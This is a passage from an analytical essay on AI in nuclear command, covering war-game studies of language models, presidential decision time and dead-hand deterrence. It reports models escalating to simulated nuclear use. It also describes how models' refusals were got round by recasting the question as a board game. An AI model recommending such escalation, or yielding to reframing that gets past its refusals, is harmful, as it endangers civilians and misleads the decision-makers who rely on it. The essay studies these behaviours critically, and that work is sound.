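Nine of the games had no deadline and could run to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one holding more territory won. Eleven of the twelve ended in an outright win, half of them well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 or above every time and won six of eight games. It was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits when it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then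 fired a tactical weapon and won. Claude's typical peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story that came with it. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons and then included the statement that "all options must be considered". The scenarios without a deadline contained nothing so direct. But the contest over minerals, which also had a deadline, did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games there, so the deadline itself probably had some effect. A cleaner test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

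### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Most reports reduced the study to one number. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), nuclear weapons "were used in 95%" of the games. Payne's paper reports that figure for two different measures, each of which comes to 20 games out of 21. The first is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can be as little as an announcement. The second is the share in which at least one side reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first measure in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

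The second meaning is close to what Axios reported but slightly overstates it. Threats to destroy cities rank above actual strikes on the scale, so a game counts as "use" even if a model only made such a threat. Payne mentions three times when a model threatened cities before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, at most three of the 20 games had no nuclear strike, so the true share of games with a strike is between 81 and 95 per cent. Some of those strikes may have been accidents.

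The figure is also the share of games, not of decisions, that included nuclear use. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice independently carried a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games would include it. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can occur in nearly every game.

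Some writers compared the models with people, although no humans played Payne's game. The newsletter Import AI (2026) wrote that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". A New York Post headline described the models as more willing to start a nuclear war than their human counterparts, and Singer called the headline accurate in AI Frontiers.

### Tests on more models

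In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It used 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision, added sentences that raised the pressure, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

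All eight models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13 per cent. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

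The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the others.

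Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found far higher launch rates in some of the same models. Nine models each had the final move in a game between two invented countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, a strike would win the game at once, and the other side could not retaliate. The table gives the share of 30 runs in English in which each of four models launched.

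| Position of the model's side | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, and only a strike can win | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 0% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Already winning | 0% | 40% | 53% | 100% |

The two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer than the Claude and Gemini models Payne tested, so newer models are not uniformly more cautious. Opus launched in most runs when it needed a strike to win, but held back when it didn't. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

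In the simulated conventional crises of October 2025, Drinkall also scored each possible strike for expected harm to civilians. The average score of the strikes that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Tests that use a single question, like the August benchmark, cannot detect a rise over the course of a crisis. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a military's choice of model also affects how much harm to civilians it risks.

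### How the set-up shapes the result

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state, with a limit of 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in 100% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
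| Touchent, in English | Choose the last move in a game | Nuclear launch in 100% of runs |

The measures differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even if they were, the table wouldn't show how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike in general, because that depends on what a test's designers ask the model to achieve and what it loses by firing.

In Payne's game, the scoring rewards escalation. A state that chooses a higher option than its opponent gains territory, and territory decides who wins. The rules Payne lists include losses of military forces but no penalty for civilian deaths. Threats to destroy cities earn much less territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw how the balance of territory changed after each turn and could learn which choices gained territory. In one game that Claude played against itself,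 one side was almost four points behind. It then threatened to destroy cities while the other side chose a lesser threat, and it went on to win outright.

The same rules help to explain why no model made a concession, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game counts territory, so a player gains nothing by giving it up, but a real leader who withdraws may save a city. The scoring did not force the models to escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself, it went 40 turns without choosing any action more escalatory than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

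Touchent deliberately removed the reasons for restraint. Touchent's prompt says that the model's leaders expect it to win, and does not mention civilians or ethics. Launching is always the best move under the game's rules, and the test measures whether a model will hold back anyway. A launch is evidence that the model didn't supply a moral objection of its own, but not that it would advise a real government to launch.

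The models may also have recognised the simulations as games. In Payne's tournament, Claude justified an aggressive move by writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and defended a threat against cities by citing its "role as aggressor". A person playing a villain in a war game might reason similarly. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. Those refusals suggest that the models distinguish between a game and a real request. If so, the launch rates measure their behaviour in games. This is only partly reassuring, since military planners also run games, and an officer who met a refusal could reword the question as Touchent did.

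League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe how easily designers can influence the result of a simulation. They set two AI players against each other in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, who had expected escalation from earlier studies, so they raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They disclosed the change, but a researcher who published only the second version would have given readers a different impression of the models.

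Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a launch rate of 40 per cent when it was already winning. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, and was 37 per cent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. With both the prompt and the reasoning in Japanese, it was 7 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that the model picks this up in training. That may be part of the explanation, but in the main experiment French prompts also cut Sonnet's launch rate from 40 per cent to zero. Four of the nine models launched almost every time in every language, so the effect appears only in some of the others. With those models, a staff officer could change the advice by adding an instruction that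 seems unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Showing that models are too aggressive requires comparing them with people under the same rules, and few such comparisons exist. Jensen and colleagues cite a war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. It compared the decisions of 107 national security experts with those of teams simulated by language models. People and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. In the North Korea exercise that Tao described, GPT-4 launched somewhat more often than people did after receiving the same false advice, but the difference means little because the model ran only ten times.

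Human war games are not a reliable standard either. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the host Jordan Schneider suggests that human players tend to resort to nuclear weapons on the last day. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under President Biden, replies that this depends on the game's purpose, because designers who want to study how to restore peace after nuclear use need somebody to use a weapon first. He adds that "some people just like to pretend to use nukes". Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the restraint of real leaders since 1945, but those leaders faced real deaths and were not scored on territory.

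### What follows for exclusion

These experiments are evidence about models that choose or recommend a course of action. They give no support to removing machine learning from missile detection. A classifier that reads radar data does not choose or recommend actions, and it has no opponent or instruction to win. Engineers can also check its output against recordings of actual missile tests. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control who appeared with Vaddi on ChinaTalk, cites the war-game studies as a reason to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. But he calls the demand for "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to help greatly with early warning.

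Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Singer thinks no leader would. The experiments are more relevant to models that draft or rank options for the president's advisers. For that use, the models' inconsistency between runs is a stronger objection than their rate of nuclear use, because it doesn't depend on how the test scores escalation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five. If two commands each ask it once, they will get conflicting advice 48 per cent of the time. In another 16 per cent of cases, both will be advised to make the threat and may treat the agreement as confirmation.

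A designer could reduce this problem by running the model many times and reporting the spread of answers. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs for anyone testing such models. But the president's advisers would have a set of percentages that changes with the wording of the question, and no obvious way to tell which wording was right. This is a good reason to keep language models from recommending nuclear options in a crisis, but it doesn't prove that they do worse than human planners, whose answers might also vary. Jensen and colleagues would like experts to answer the same scenarios so that researchers can compare their answers with the models'.

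The experiments provide little evidence about a model that only summarises intelligence for a person. None of them measures how often a summary leaves out a crucial fact, and a model could make that error without any preference for escalation.

Some researchers want to use these simulations for planning before a crisis. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that models can help planners find mistaken assumptions by exploring many ways a conflict might develop. He criticises abstract games like Payne's and instead simulates specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. In his runs, countries tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional campaign, rather than when the state is collapsing. The strikes usually stay limited, and few wars end in a clear victory. Keay reports that exercises with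 human players led him to the same view of when nuclear use is most likely.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Keay gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games before it starts. The model may be returning the assumptions it received. Still, a planner can learn from a simulation without believing its forecast. If a small change in the starting conditions turns a stalemate into a nuclear exchange, the planner has a reason to examine that condition, and months to do it. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a similar effort by American intelligence officers, in which six people played a war game alongside AI agents with assigned temperaments. It reports early signs that such games could improve analysts' work.

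Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, also defends simulation as a way to refine strategic theory, and says that more research is needed as models begin to advise human strategists. Instability disqualifies a model as an adviser in a crisis, but it does less harm in simulation, because planners can run a scenario hundreds of times and study why the results differ. But under American doctrine, planning is a function of nuclear command, so total exclusion would forbid using such simulations to draw up war plans, while a ban on AI advice during a crisis would allow it.

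## Whether faster machines shorten or lengthen the time to deliberate

The third argument for exclusion is that faster machines leave leaders less time to think. Supporters of AI in warning systems claim that software which assesses an attack quickly leaves the president more of the half hour before impact to decide. The dispute is about decision time, the minutes between when a leader receives an assessed warning and the last moment an order can take effect.

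### How the minutes add up

If a country wants to launch before the incoming warheads land, its leader's decision time is a matter of subtraction:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − convening − transmission and execution

Detection lasts until a sensor registers the launch, and assessment lasts until officers have judged whether it is an attack. Convening means getting the president and advisers on the line and briefing them. The last stage runs from the president's order until the missiles have left their silos.

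*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former launch officer for land-based missiles, gives a minute-by-minute timeline of a hypothetical Russian attack on the United States. A satellite detects the rocket plumes after one minute, and warning teams have three more minutes to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. Officers spend the next five minutes reaching the president and whichever advisers they can find, and STRATCOM's commander briefs them for one. The first Russian warheads may land at minute 27. Sending and authenticating the launch order takes five minutes, and the American missiles need five more to leave their silos. The president must therefore decide by minute 17, seven minutes after the briefing ends.

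Other published figures range from 2 to 28 minutes, largely because they measure different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimate only the president's share of the time. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, and an article in War on the Rocks subtract only the time for the launch procedure, so their figures include the time for detecting and assessing the attack.

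| Source | What the minutes are for | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Weighing options and alternatives | 2 to 3 at best |
| Blair | Hearing updates, consulting and deciding | Up to 7 |
| Congressional Research Service | Absorbing the information, reviewing options and deciding | Less than 10 |
| Lewis, submarine-launched missiles | Warning and decision | Up to 18 |
| War on the Rocks | Detection, assessment, communication and decision | 25 |
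| Lewis, land-based missiles | Warning and decision | Up to 28 |

Missiles fired from closer range leave less time to deliberate. On the most efficient path, ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, a ballistic missile flies for √(2*R*/*g*), where *R* is the range and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 11 minutes for a missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres off the coast, and about 6 minutes for one that travels 700 kilometres, roughly the distance from Islamabad to Delhi. A flatter path takes less time. The other steps in Blair's timeline add up to 20 minutes, about nine minutes longer than the flight from the submarine. No software could close that gap by speeding up the assessment alone.

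The submarine case matters most if the target is Washington. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) call an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time.

### The claim that AI buys time

Mineiro argued for AI at the CSIS debate, saying that decisions about nuclear weapons "deserve every second" they can get. She estimated that an intercontinental missile's flight lasts 25 to 30 minutes, "with very little flex", so any extra time to deliberate has to come from the steps in between, which she wants software to speed up. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* adds that command centre staff may still type in information by hand or read it out over secure telephones, which suggests that some of the delay is clerical.

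An invented example illustrates her point. Suppose a missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, detection takes 3, assessment 5, convening 2, and transmission and execution 10. That leaves the president 10 minutes to deliberate. If AI cuts the assessment from 5 minutes to 1, the president has 14, an increase of 40 per cent. But those four minutes can be lost in several ways.

| What changes | Calculation | Decision time |
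|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 − 3 − 5 − 2 − 10 | 10 minutes |
| AI assesses the attack in 1 minute | 30 − 3 − 1 − 2 − 10 | 14 minutes |
| AI does so, but the attack arrives 4 minutes sooner | 26 − 3 − 1 − 2 − 10 | 10 minutes |
| AI does so, but the war plan requires the order 4 minutes earlier | 30 − 3 − 1 − 2 − 14 | 10 minutes |
| AI does so, but people spend 6 minutes on doubts about its report | 30 − 3 − 1 − 6 − 2 − 10 | 8 minutes |

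An adversary could shorten its missiles' flight time by moving its submarines closer or buying faster missiles. It might do so for unrelated reasons, or because it had learned that the other side could now launch more quickly.

Planners could use the minutes saved by faster machines to launch earlier, even if an adversary did nothing to shorten the time available. An order that arrives four minutes earlier gives the missiles a better chance of escaping an attack, and estimates of how long they need already differ. A 1975 RAND report, one of the documents on launch on warning published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A cautious planner would want a margin for delays. Michael Hayden, a retired general, said in a remark quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New Interactive*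 that the system's designers wanted quick and firm action, and that the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

Doubt about the software, which Scharre raised in reply to Mineiro, takes the most time when the evidence is ambiguous. When a warning is clearly an attack or clearly a false alarm, nobody argues about the machine's report and the president keeps all four minutes. When it is unclear, the advisers may argue until the four minutes are gone, though that is when the president most needs the time. An average over all warnings would hide this loss in the ambiguous cases.

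Blair's figures point to a further limit on Mineiro's argument. Blair allows three minutes for assessment, so even instant software would raise the president's time only from 7 minutes to 10. Those extra minutes would also come at the beginning, when the president has satellite data but no radar confirmation. Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, and software cannot speed this up because the missiles must first rise above the radars' horizon. A president who waits for the last radar report has two minutes left before the deadline at minute 17, with or without AI.

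Larger savings would have to come from convening or from transmission and execution, which together take 16 of Blair's 27 minutes. Faster execution would let the president decide later, leaving more time after the radars report. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that fewer steps can mean fewer safeguards in an accident. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Crews might notice such a mistake during the minutes they spend authenticating an order.

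Chambers and colleagues suggest assembling the advisers before any missile is launched, when intelligence picks up signs that an adversary is preparing to strike. That could save more time than any gain from processing radar data faster. But the evidence at that stage is weaker. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing a first strike may look much like one that fears an attack and is preparing to launch once one is under way.

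### War at machine speed

Critics of faster machines worry as much about the conventional war that might come before a nuclear one. Horowitz and colleagues note that an autonomous aircraft or air-defence system can react faster than one that waits for a person. Many such small gains could speed up a whole campaign until the people in charge cannot keep up. Some Chinese scholars call that point a "battlefield singularity".

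A nuclear-armed government facing such a campaign might fear losing within hours, or being unable to tell that it was losing. It might then put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, automate more of the launch process or plan to strike first. Each step would protect it against a sudden defeat but also make a mistaken launch more likely. The formula for decision time omits this pressure because the pressure begins before anyone has fired a nuclear missile.

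The economist Thomas Schelling called the advantage of acting first a "premium on haste". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader expects a loss of 60 from striking first, because the enemy would retaliate. Waiting leads to no loss if the enemy does not attack and a loss of 100 if it does. If *q* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the average loss from waiting is 100*q*, so a leader who only wanted to minimise losses would strike first when *q* exceeded 60 per cent. If faster weapons raise the loss from being hit first to 150, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. The enemy's leader can do the same calculation, which gives each side a reason to raise its estimate of *q*.

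The KGB's Cold War computer program VRYAN shows that software can add to this pressure without being fast. It compared the strength of the two superpowers and was meant to help Soviet leaders judge when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to feed it information that fitted their leaders' fears, and its results then reinforced those fears.

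James Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts part of Mineiro's case. He grants that AI tools can improve commanders' picture of the battlefield and seem to give them more time to deliberate. But he argues that they also speed up the war, which leaves less time for decisions overall. He is particularly concerned about signals between enemies. A leader in a crisis often needs to show both resolve and restraint, for instance by moving forces forward while making clear that they will hold their fire. The other side needs time to interpret such a message, and Johnson expects time pressure to make them miss its subtler part.

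These arguments are mostly deductive, as Johnson says of his own, and no war between nuclear powers has tested them. The 2026 war with Iran gives some evidence for the first step, since Agahi reports that AI significantly reduced the time the US military needed for targeting. Agahi also cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence. If so, the military used too little of the time it saved to check the intelligence. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show how a nuclear power would respond to losing at that pace.

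Horowitz and colleagues also describe how automation could calm a crisis. Software that sorts large amounts of sensor data could show leaders that no surprise attack was under way, and an adversary who knew it was being watched would have less to gain from trying one. They suggest that speed may help when only one side has it but do harm when both do. A government deciding whether to buy faster systems mainly sees the benefit of having them when its adversary does not.

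### Horowitz's reassessment

Michael Horowitz returned to the question in 2026, after two years at the Pentagon, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He still thinks that fear of a fast conventional defeat could push states towards launch on warning or towards giving commanders advance authority to fire. Hypersonic missiles could have a similar effect, but he argues that AI both increases speed and tempts people to leave judgement to the machine.

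He now gives more space to the other side. Quicker recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for the leader. Armed forces want systems that work and that they control, so they have strong reasons not to automate warning completely. War plans already allow for conventional defeat and hurried decisions, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that this last reply is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one endangers the other.

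Horowitz concludes that much depends on whether a state trusts its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. In the calculation above, a state with secure forces loses little more by being hit first than by striking first. If both losses are 60, the threshold for striking first rises to 100 per cent, and speed matters little. States without that confidence have more reason to take risks with automation, and he suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples.

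China shows how such a state might use faster software. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about believing a false one, and that China was investing in AI decision support partly to recognise a disarming strike sooner. A government with that fear would use the saved minutes to make sure it could launch rather than to reconsider the decision. An audience member at the CSIS debate asked whether China's expected move towards launch on warning raised the stakes. Mineiro answered that the AI she had in mind would be used long before a launch and that the tolerance for risk was already zero. She was talking about the American system and did not address how China might respond if that system became faster.

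There is still so little evidence that Horowitz's argument is most useful for showing that the optimistic account could be right about some countries and the pessimistic account about others.

### What deliberation needs besides minutes

Ten quiet minutes with the right advisers might help a president more than fourteen without them. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend training the advisers, keeping the conference lines working in every scenario and translating military language into terms an elected official can use. These measures make better use of the time a president already has, without requiring AI.

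Deliberation may also require contact with the adversary. The hotline between Washington and Moscow carries written messages, which someone has to draft, translate and answer. A president would be unlikely to send a question and receive a reply in seven minutes, and not much more likely to in eleven. A longer decision time also does not let a president reverse the decision after launch, since nobody can recall a land-based missile.

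Psychological research gives some support to the idea that extra minutes help. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people choosing between gambles worked faster under a time limit and, when the limit was tighter, also ignored some of the information. A president with more time might therefore consider more of the evidence. But the time limits in such experiments are usually only seconds long, and the stakes are small.

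Other experiments suggest that the order of information matters too. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund reported in 1983 that people judging a job candidate under time pressure gave more weight to what they had heard first. A president who first sees a machine's assessment of "probable attack" could likewise give too little weight to a radar report that arrives ten minutes later. If so, faster software would give the president more time but also a stronger first impression. An early display that reported only what the sensors had measured would reduce this risk. Horowitz and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the Soviet system of 1983, which could have reported a "flash" instead of a "missile strike".

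Horowitz argues that time pressure pushes leaders towards what Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast and automatic, and away from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. But in 2009 Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had studied how firefighters make decisions, agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions if their surroundings are regular enough and they get plenty of practice with feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, but no president has ever had feedback on a decision to launch, so presidents particularly need slow reasoning.

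More time would not correct every error. Johnson cites studies in which the quality of decisions follows a curve as stress rises, rather than falling steadily, so a little pressure may do no harm. Chambers and colleagues list bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload as separate causes of miscalculation. A president could spend all fourteen minutes discussing a false report that nobody in the conference had reason to question.

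### Ending launch on warning

A country could gain far more time by no longer trying to launch before the warheads land, because it would not have to decide while the missiles were in flight. Even in Blair's scenario, American submarines begin firing only 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded. The submarines can wait for hours or longer, provided that someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can reach them.

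The deadline exists mainly because an enemy can target the silos of land-based missiles. As early as 1968, a Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit American missiles still in their silos, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The United States adopted launch under attack as a posture in 1979, as War on the Rocks recounts. Critics inside the government objected at the time, and outside analysts summarised by the Congressional Research Service still argue that the time pressure could start a nuclear war by accident.

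Proposals for change differ in how much they would remove. A president could keep the missiles ready but plan not to use them on warning alone. Lewis wants the old debate about taking missiles off alert to be about giving the president as much time as possible. The Japan Times (2017) reported on strategists who wanted to scrap the land-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls on the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation and connects this directly with AI, which it predicts will compress the time for human judgement. The Rome Declaration also calls for longer decision times.

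The standard reply is that waiting could leave the forces exposed to a first strike. Chambers and colleagues accept that giving up prompt launch could reduce hurried mistakes, but they advise against it. They argue that a president might need to fire before an attack destroyed the weapons or cut the links to them, and that adversaries and allies would know the option was gone. They prefer to make the forces and communications harder to destroy, so that a president feels less pressure to launch promptly.

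How strong this reply is depends on what would survive. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* simulates Russian strikes on the American silos. In the largest, Russia aims three warheads at each of 214 silos and four at each of the other 186, or 1,386 in all. The United States would still have its submarines at sea, which between them carry many more warheads than it would need to devastate Russia. The article argues that if the attack were real, the United States would retaliate anyway, so the threat to launch early adds little to what deters Russia. This is persuasive about the weapons but less so about command. If the first warheads killed the president and cut communications with the submarines, their survival might not be enough. (A dead hand is one proposed solution to that problem.)

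Removing the silos would also have a drawback, because an attacker hoping to disarm the United States would have far fewer targets on land. In the simulated attack, the silos absorb 1,386 warheads that Russia could otherwise use elsewhere. Taking missiles off alert has a different weakness. If two countries both began to restore their missiles to readiness in a crisis, each might fear being second. A president who keeps the silo missiles as they are and plans to wait avoids both problems, but could still launch early out of fear.

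AI could weaken this alternative by helping an enemy find submarines. Horowitz and colleagues think this fear is probably exaggerated. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited endurance, and signals travel poorly through water. An attacker would also have to find and sink all the submarines at almost the same time. But a government that merely believed its submarines were vulnerable might go back to launching on warning.

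Waiting is riskier for smaller nuclear powers. A country with a few dozen missiles on land and no submarines at sea could lose nearly all of them if it waited. The states that most need more time to decide are therefore often those for which this remedy is most dangerous, while the United States could adopt it at comparatively little risk.

### AI or the alert posture

The time to decide was already short before AI. Odom had four or five minutes left during the false alarm over Oregon in 1979, and Blair's seven-minute estimate does not depend on any learned software. Removing AI from nuclear command would not add a minute to either figure. Because launch on warning creates the deadline, short decision times give little support to the case for total exclusion.

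Exclusion also would not stop war at machine speed, because the drones and targeting software that could cause a sudden defeat belong to conventional forces. A state that kept AI out of its own nuclear system could still face a conventional campaign that left its leaders only hours to decide. Limits on attacking nuclear forces and their command systems with conventional weapons would address that danger more directly.

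The argument does apply to AI inside nuclear command where faster assessment leads planners or adversaries to bring deadlines forward. A country that launches on warning may lose minutes of decision time if it refuses faster software, so it has a reason to accept the risk of a learned program's errors. A country that plans to ride out an attack gains little from saving four minutes, so it would lose much less by excluding such software from its warning system. Ending launch on warning would therefore make exclusion easier to defend, and would add more decision time than exclusion could.

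Erin Dumbacher thinks reforms to American retaliation policy are unlikely. If the policy stays, a government that installs faster assessment software could at least fix the president's deadline in the war plan, so that no planner could later make it earlier. It could not control how soon an adversary's missiles arrive.

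## Whether removing human judgement strengthens deterrence

Defenders of AI in nuclear command usually deny that it would displace human judgement, but a few strategists accept that it might and see this as an advantage. A country deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it will retaliate, and a leader who can reconsider at the last moment may decide not to retaliate. On this view, the freedom to reconsider makes threats harder to believe, whereas Orlando credits it with keeping deterrence stable.

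### The commitment problem

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it. This is called the commitment problem. Suppose an American president has promised to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons. Once the attack has begun, keeping the promise would expose American cities to retaliation, so the president might prefer to break it. The attacker can foresee this, so the promise may not prevent the attack.

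In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggests that a country can solve the problem by giving up its ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy must decide whether to advance against troops who can only fight. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have left the United States no graceful way to stay out of the war. Leaders have also tried to create the same effect with words. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically."

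Schelling did not want the American government to depend on performances like Khrushchev's. But he thought a country would not be crazy to commit itself credibly to carrying out a threat, provided that the adversary was in control of its own actions and understood what would follow if it broke the rules.

An attacker who gains *G* if nobody retaliates and loses *L* if somebody does will expect to lose by attacking when the chance of retaliation exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times the gain, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. An attacker who thinks a president is 50 per cent likely to retaliate therefore already has ample reason to hold back, and a machine that guaranteed retaliation would add little. Automation could add more where the chance of human retaliation seems close to zero, as it might when a country threatens to use nuclear weapons over a distant territory,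 or after a surprise attack has killed its leaders.

### Kavka's paradox

Even if an irrevocable threat works, it may be wrong to make it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. In the version printed in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout and dust might even destroy the human race. The nation therefore believes it would be wrong to retaliate. Yet intending to retaliate may save millions of lives, and if the intention prevents the attack, nobody has to act on it.

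This conflicts with the wrongful intentions principle, which *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) examines. The principle is that if an act would be wrong in some situation, it is also wrong to intend to do it if that situation arises. Kavka thinks the principle fails here, and that a leader may be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. But a rational and morally good leader cannot simply decide to have that intention, knowing there would be no good reason to act on it when the time came, and so would have to become a worse person to deter the attack.

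A leader who could never bring himself to retaliate could switch on a machine that would, but he would still be responsible for switching it on. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill the millions of people whom Kavka thinks it would be wrong to kill, whereas a surviving leader could refuse to. The machine might also fire when nobody had attacked. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, points out that forming a deterrent intention may be wrong for a separate reason, such as that it is too risky. That objection is stronger against a machine, since a person can drop an intention on learning that an alarm was false.

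Opponents of a dead hand don't need the wrongful intentions principle. Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is immoral because of the intention behind it, but believes there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026), outlines how it worked. Once someone activated it, a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors could detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. The system then checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in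 a protected bunker. Rockets would then fly over the country, transmitting launch codes to the surviving nuclear forces.

The Soviet Perimeter system required a person to activate it and an official in a bunker to decide whether to launch. Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls Perimeter "semiautomated". Some accounts omit the official and describe the rockets as launching automatically once the communications link was lost, although Perimeter delegated the launch decision to that official.

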